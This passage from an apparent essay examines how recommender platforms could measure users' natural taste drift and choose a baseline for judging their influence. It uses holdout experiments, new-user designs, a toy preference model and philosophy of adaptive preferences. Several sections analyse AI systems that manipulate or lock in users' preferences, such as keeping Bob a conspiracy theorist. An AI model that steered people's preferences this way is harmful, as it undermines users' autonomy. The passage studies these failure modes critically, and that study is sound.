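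A platform can withhold personalization and leave every safety filter on, so a natural-drift holdout need not repeat what TikTok did. It could still do harm, however. TipTop users who had previously seen the fewest toxic posts saw about 13 a month with the random feed, compared with 10 for similar users who kept the algorithm. The seven-day limit also conflicts with the purpose of the baseline, since a week is far too short to learn how tastes develop over years.

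### The new-user design in drug research

Zhu, Ma and Li (2023) explain in *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* that researchers often compare showing someone an item to giving a patient a treatment. By that analogy, almost everyone in a platform's logs was already on the treatment when the study began. Drug-safety researchers have a standard method for this problem, the new-user design. Her, Rouette and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology*. It includes only people who start a drug after a washout period, such as 12 months without a prescription for it, and follows them from when they start.

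People who have taken a drug for years are a misleading sample because those it harmed early on may have stopped taking it or died. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, give the example of hormone replacement therapy. An observational study that compared women already using it with non-users suggested that it reduced the risk of coronary heart disease. A later randomized trial found that it increased the risk. Other researchers then reanalysed the observational data, comparing women who were starting the therapy with women who were not, and also found an increased risk.

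A second reason for the design is that a drug may already have changed the characteristics researchers would like to adjust for. Recommender data can have the same problem. An engineer might match each long-standing user with a newcomer who has the same taste. But if the old system moved the long-standing user's taste from 0.3 to 0.7, her match will be a newcomer who was at 0.7 all along, and the comparison will remove the change the engineer wants to find.

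Following newcomers from the day they join avoids both mistakes, as long as the engineer keeps track of those who leave. It also yields less data, which Her and colleagues list among the design's drawbacks. It corrects only the starting point, because the old system soon influences newcomers who get the ordinary feed.

The analogy is weakest for the washout period. Medical researchers can check prescription records, but a platform rarely knows what a newcomer has been watching elsewhere. The average TipTop user in Kalra's sample opened an account in 2022, about two years after India banned TikTok and TipTop gained much of its market share. Many of these newcomers may have brought tastes from TikTok. They also had other feeds. Indians spend about 142 minutes a day on social media, or over 70 hours a month, while the average user in the sample spent only seven hours a month on TipTop.

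Suppose a new user keeps using a rival feed that closes a tenth of the gap between her taste and 0.9 at each step. Even if the new platform has no effect on her taste, she settles at 0.6, halfway between her natural resting point of 0.3 and the rival's slates at 0.9. Keeping her in a holdout group for longer will not bring her closer to 0.3.

Drug researchers sometimes compare patients who switch to a new drug with similar patients who stay on the old one. A platform could likewise compare people who arrive from a rival with people who stay there, if it could observe both groups. That would measure the effect of switching feeds, but not how tastes develop without any feed.

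The share of people in India who use the internet rose from 20% to 46% between 2018 and 2022, so many new users there were encountering recommender systems for the first time. Such users are probably the best available source of tastes that no feed has shaped directly. But they may differ from established users in age, income and other ways, so their natural drift may be a poor guide to other people's.

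### Feeds without profiling

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict someone's interests. These versions could supply years of data at little extra cost, since platforms have to run them anyway.

Users choose non-profiled feeds, so those who do may differ from other users, as people who had chosen X's chronological feed did. Many of them probably used the profiled feed first, so their baseline is also contaminated.

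A feed without profiling may still not be neutral. The platform could rank posts by overall popularity, which depends on what recommenders have promoted to other users.

A platform can remove the self-selection by randomly choosing whom to encourage to switch to the non-profiled feed, then comparing everyone it encouraged with everyone it did not, whether or not they switched. This makes the effect harder to detect. If encouragement raises the share of people on the non-profiled feed from 5% to 15%, the difference between the groups is only a tenth of the effect on those who switch, and detecting it takes about 100 times as many people as detecting the full effect would.

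Researchers outside the company can also assign feeds themselves. *The Long-Term Effects of Personalization* describes an experiment in which 500 US YouTube users installed a browser extension for three months. For a randomly chosen subset, the extension replaced some personalized recommendations with the generic ones YouTube shows logged-out users. This method needs no cooperation from YouTube, but the participants are existing users and only part of what they see changes.

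### A small, long experiment with newcomers

The table compares how well these sources deal with a contaminated start and contaminated dynamics. None removes a contaminated environment, because their users still encounter content, and often people, that earlier recommenders have influenced.

| Source | What is random | Duration | Contaminated start | Contaminated dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random insertions (KuaiRand) | One item in some lists | About two weeks | Remains | Mostly remain |
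| Boosted categories (Netflix) | Part of the slate | Five weeks | Remains | Reduced near existing slates |
| Random feed (TipTop) | Who gets the feed, and its posts | Over ten months | Remains, unless tastes return | Reduced, if posts come from the whole catalogue |
| Holdout group (Twitter) | Who gets personalization | Four years at the time of the study | Removed for the new ranking | Removed for the new ranking, apart from spillover |
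| Newcomers on the ordinary feed | Nothing | Open-ended | Reduced | Remain |
| Non-profiled feed | Nothing, unless the platform randomizes encouragement | Open-ended | Usually remains | Reduced, but mixed with self-selection |

Newcomers have the cleanest starting point and randomized slates give the cleanest dynamics, so a platform can combine the two. It would recruit a small group of consenting adults as they sign up, and proceed as follows:

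1. Before showing anyone a personalized slate, measure their tastes with a few random items and ask which other feeds they use.
2. Assign them at random to slates with different mixes of content, including mixes calmer than any in the old logs, and keep them there for months.
3. Later, move a random part of each group to another group's mix.
4. Fit the preference-dynamics model to some of the groups and test its forecasts on the others.

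In the running example, suppose two groups start at 0.3, and the first gets $s = 0.3$ while the second gets $s = 0.7$. After ten steps the first group is still at 0.30 and the second has risen to 0.56. The engineer can recover $r = 0.2$, $k = 0.1$ and $m = 0.3$ from these results. The model predicts that people who move from the second mix to the first will be back at 0.31 after another ten steps. If they are still at 0.45, tastes do not return as readily as the model predicts, and its forecasts for long-standing users will be wrong too.

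The experiment does not have to be large. If people's tastes vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, about 1,500 people are enough to estimate a group's average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. By comparison, 1% of TikTok's US users would be at least 1.8 million people, according to the company's document. The experiment would need more people if it measured separate baselines for different kinds of user, or if many participants dropped out. Recruiting at sign-up also avoids a bias that Sigerson and colleagues describe, in which short experiments include too many highly active users because they are more likely to be online at the time.

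The duration is harder to determine. The workshop participants said that a change in ranking on social media takes about a month to reach half its long-run effect on the number of daily users. If tastes changed at the same speed, 97% of an initial difference would disappear in five months. But nobody has established that they do, and Facebook's two-year reversal suggests that some effects take much longer.

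Adding a group of people without accounts would help to detect any constant effect of having a feed, which varying the slates cannot reveal. The platform could randomly choose some volunteers to wait a few months for their accounts and survey them on the same tastes as everyone else. It would also have to ask what they used in the meantime, since many would probably open another app.

The engineer can then use the model for long-standing users, assuming they respond to slates as newcomers do. Starting the forecast from their present tastes would still build past influence into the baseline. The engineer could instead start from the tastes of newcomers of similar age and background. For a user now at 0.7, this would put the baseline close to 0.3. It assumes she once resembled those newcomers, which the platform can check only for users whose early records it has kept.

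Tastes and catalogues change, so the platform would need to recruit a new group every year or so. If newcomers start at 0.30 one year and 0.35 the next, public taste may have changed, or recommenders may have influenced more of what people see before they join. If the platform keeps the earlier groups' data and forecasts from both starting points, it avoids adopting the newer figure as the natural baseline by default.

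## Which state of a user counts as uninfluenced

Suppose a platform's engineers knew every user's history and exactly how tastes respond to slates. They could correctly forecast a user's taste under any policy, or under none, but they would still have to decide which forecast to use as the baseline.

At least four states could count as uninfluenced. The baseline could describe the user as she was before she joined, as she would become if the system stopped today, or as she would become if shown random or chronological content. It could also describe an idealized user who can see all content, take it all in and fully control how her preferences develop, as in the 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues.

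### How the candidates rank two policies

In the running example, the old system has held a user's taste for sensational news at 0.7, and the platform is choosing between two replacements. A calm policy, with $s = 0.3$, would bring her to 0.31 in ten steps. A moderate one, with $s = 0.65$, would bring her to 0.54. The penalty is again the size of the gap between her taste and the baseline after ten steps. Suppose that 60% of the catalogue is sensational, as are 80% of the posts from accounts she follows. (The penalties come from unrounded tastes.)

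| Baseline | Forecast at step 10 | Penalty for the calm policy | Penalty for the moderate policy | Lower penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her taste before she joined | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.24 | Calm |
| The system stops today | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.10 | Moderate |
| Random slates | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.03 | Moderate |
| Chronological feed | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.10 | Moderate |
| Idealized user | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Calm if the forecast is below 0.42 |

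The engineers agree on all the facts but get opposite rankings. With the chronological baseline, the penalty for keeping her at 0.7 would be 0.06, so the old system would beat both replacements.

Using the news reader's taste before she joined as the baseline assumes that this taste was her own and that any later change is suspect. That is hard to defend for someone who joined at 13 and is now 25. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that serves the preferences its user, Charlie, had at the start. If Charlie initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later. This baseline also rewards a system for changing people. A system could lower its penalty by showing the news reader no sensational stories, which would return her to 0.31 in three steps.

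A baseline that starts from a user's current state takes the past as given. Farquhar and colleagues do this when they define natural preferences by a default action. This suits their aim of removing any incentive to influence users, because a system can't change the past. A system can still change people as a side effect, and they call a part of the world "stable" if these side effects are unlikely to be bad. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but regard proving that any system is stable as an open challenge.

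Researchers who use a random-slate baseline assume that the catalogue is a fair sample of what people could be reading. People who argue for a chronological feed usually assume that the accounts a user follows are a neutral guide to what she wants, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm*, an essay on measuring the reach platforms give to content. Other researchers have compared a recommender with a different recommender, or with having no platform at all. Carroll and colleagues had to choose a baseline even for a toy example about clickbait in their 2024 paper. They treated showing ordinary news as "doing nothing" because a site that ranks posts by upvotes would probably show it by default, and they called this choice somewhat arbitrary.

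The idealized user resembles the "ideal observer" of moral philosophy, whose judgements carry weight because the observer is fully informed, impartial and calm. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach such a state. Full information also would not settle which version of the user does the choosing. If the news reader gained complete control over her tastes today, she would choose them partly based on what she likes now. She might keep her taste at 0.7, whereas she might have kept it at 0.3 if she had been given that control as a newcomer.

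### Whether anyone is ever uninfluenced

One objection is that looking for an uninfluenced state is misguided, because nobody has preferences free of outside influence. Friends, advertisers, schools, political campaigns and other platforms change what people want, many of them on purpose. Outside influence shaped tastes in news before social media too. A media elite used to decide which stories and opinions deserved attention, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Algorithmic Displacement of Social Trust*. The same essay warns that defining amplification as a departure from a baseline feed can excuse whatever that feed does as neutral.

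The 0.3 in the running example could conceal influences of this kind. Suppose the user's upbringing pulls her taste towards 0.1 and her friends pull it towards 0.5, each closing a twentieth of the gap per step. Together they produce exactly the natural-drift term:

$$0.05\,(0.1 - u) + 0.05\,(0.5 - u) = 0.1\,(0.3 - u)$$

So 0.3 is her taste given the friends she has, not her taste free of all influence. 0.1 would not be free of influence either, since her parents also got their tastes from somewhere.

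A baseline does not have to describe a person free of all influence, because it only has to isolate the effect of one system. Researchers can test a blood-pressure drug on patients whose diets and jobs also affect their blood pressure, since those factors are much the same with the drug and without it. Likewise, the influence of a user's friends cancels out when her behavior with the recommender is compared to her behavior without it, as long as the recommender has not changed her friends too.

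Whether the reply covers influence inherited from the same company's earlier system depends on what counts as "one system". Suppose the new version keeps the user at 0.7 for ten steps. The penalty is zero compared with the old version still running, 0.26 compared with having no recommender from today, and 0.40 compared with never having had one from this company.

All three comparisons isolate an effect, but the first two treat the old version's influence as part of the background, like the influence of friends. Designers can leave friends' influence in the baseline because the company did not cause it, but that reason doesn't apply to the company's own earlier recommender. If designers judge each version only by the shift it adds, small shifts can add up over many versions, just as they do when a platform keeps refitting its baseline.

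A simulation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay on amplification shows how an earlier bias can disappear from a measurement. It has 100 accounts whose interests follow the same distribution. At each step, the system shows each user the posts closest to her current interest, but ranks posts by a favoured group of accounts higher. She follows each account she sees with 5% probability. After 50 steps, the researchers count how often the favoured accounts appear in the ranked feeds over five more steps, and divide by how often they appear in chronological feeds.

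If the system now favours the group only slightly, the ratio is below one, so the group seems disadvantaged. Even with very strong favouritism, the ratio is barely above one. This happens because the favoured accounts gained so many followers in the first 50 steps that they fill the chronological feeds too. The ratio correctly measures what the ranking adds today, but anyone who used it to measure the company's whole influence would be badly wrong. The simulation covers only the reach of accounts, so it does not show how much users' tastes would change.

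### How a system can keep Bob a conspiracy theorist

Inherited influence might fade once a system starts to serve people's natural preferences. In the toy model, Bob hates conspiracy theories until exposure makes him a believer, but he returns to his original views as soon as the system does nothing for one step, so the influence on him should fade at once.

In an appendix to the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues analyze a system that scores its actions by Bob's natural preferences but replans at every step. If Bob has not been exposed, the system leaves him alone. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one forever. Each plan starts from Bob's current state, so its first action is scored by the preferences of a conspiracy theorist, who wants more of the same. His recovery would affect the scoring only from the second step, which the system never reaches because it replans first.

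This failure can occur even when the designers know exactly how Bob would change on his own. In the running example, suppose a system keeps the user's taste at 0.7 and the platform measures the penalty one step ahead, restarting the forecast from her current taste each time. Natural drift would lower her taste by 0.04 in one step, so the penalty is 0.04 at every step. If the platform instead ran a single forecast from the start, the penalty would reach 0.35 after twenty steps and approach 0.40.

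The result is lock-in, even though the baseline allows for natural drift. Surveying users again may not help, because the news reader will truthfully report a taste of 0.7. New answers can correct a model that has fallen behind a person's changing views, but here the model already matches the views that the system itself is maintaining.

### Why the mathematics does not identify the legitimate self

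Most readers will think Bob's original self should decide what he sees. Carroll and colleagues compare him with Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. When tired, she does not want the nudge, but if she gets it, she becomes energetic and is glad of it. From then on, she wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired, although she knows she won't want it at the time.

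Many people would side with the energetic Diana, or at least hesitate. Yet the two examples are mathematically identical, with the same number of states and actions, the same transitions and the same scores. Any general rule that protects the original Bob from being converted must therefore also leave Diana on the couch. No formula based on this structure alone can give different answers for the two cases, even if one thinks the right answers differ.

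The running example has the same limitation. Let $u$ be a user's preference for long investigative reports over sensational news. A system that raises $u$ from 0.3 to 0.7 follows the same equation and incurs the same penalty of 0.40, although many users might welcome the change.

Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on the model leaving out relevant facts, such as whether the system deceived anyone. But they think it would be very hard in practice to get all the relevant information from people and express it as scores. A social media platform, for example, would need a rule that works for hobbies, travel and political parties alike. A natural-drift baseline doesn't rank a user's possible selves by merit, but it still ranks them by giving priority to whichever self would have developed without the system.

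### When an influenced preference becomes the person's own

Philosophers have long debated a similar problem with adaptive preferences, which are preferences that shift to fit the options people have. The best-known treatment is Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster was concerned with changes that people don't intend. If the fox no longer wants the grapes, his contentment is poor evidence that he is better off without them. A recommender also determines what a user can easily reach, so her satisfaction with her feed may be equally poor evidence that the feed is good for her.

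The simulated users in the 2022 experiment behave rather like the fox, in that they come to prefer what they expect the system to show them. But in the economic theory behind that simulation, such changes are choices. A user who decides to learn to enjoy what her friends watch can more fairly call her new taste her own than one who drifts into it, even if the two users' logs are identical.

Later writers have judged adaptive preferences less harshly. In *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), Donald Bruckner argues that many are rational to pursue, and that these differ from the fox's because the person endorses them. On this view, a preference produced by manipulation may still be rational to pursue. The news reader may have made friends through the stories she follows, or taken a job at a tabloid. If she learns how the old system changed her taste and still wants to keep it, a platform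 that overrides her treats who she is now as a fault to correct.

Endorsement can itself be a product of the influence, however, as Bob's is. Carroll and colleagues discuss two tests that philosophers have proposed for nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein consider a nudge legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge afterwards. Richard Pettigrew objects that a manipulated person might pass this test, and suggests that people should approve both before and after. Carroll and colleagues extend Pettigrew's condition to whole policies. A policy $\pi$ is "unambiguously desirable" if

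$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable state } \theta$$

where $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total value a person in state $\theta$ would expect from the policy, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. In other words, no version of the person may prefer that the system had done nothing.

The test allows some influence. Carroll and colleagues imagine Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so a system may encourage either career. But for both Bob and Diana, the test allows only doing nothing, so it blocks the welcome nudge along with the manipulation.

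The same test can also count against undoing old influence. At 0.3, the news reader might have objected to slates that would take her to 0.7, and at 0.7 she might object to slates that would take her back. The calm policy brings her to 0.31 in ten steps, when she would have reached only 0.44 on her own, so 0.13 of that change is new influence. Real engineers would also have to estimate her earlier taste. If they slightly overestimated the old recommender's pull, they could steer her towards a taste of 0, which she never had.

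A system that serves a user's earlier preferences can also make the present user miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. Without the system he would keep longing for it, so his natural preferences always favour poetry. A system that scores its actions by those preferences pushes him into becoming a poet and keeps him there, although he now rates each further step at −10. The baseline is perfectly accurate in this case, so the harm comes from using the baseline self's wishes as the goal.

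Simply accepting present preferences faces a serious objection, though. If an influenced taste counts fully as soon as the user endorses it, a company profits from changing people quickly and thoroughly, then saying that it respects what they want. The news reader has an interest in not being pushed again, but that does not reduce the company's responsibility for pushing them the first time.

A platform can address both concerns by using a different baseline for each purpose. To assess how much its recommenders have changed her in total, it would compare her taste with the 0.30 she would have had without them. To decide whether its current system is adding influence, it would compare her taste with the 0.44 she would reach if the system stopped today. That forecast would run from a fixed date so that the system can't keep her taste where it is. The platform would not reward the system for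 bringing her down to 0.30 faster than she would get there by herself. If it thinks she might want that, it can tell her what it has found and offer her a calmer feed. Her answer would still reflect her current taste of 0.7, but she would know how she came to have it.
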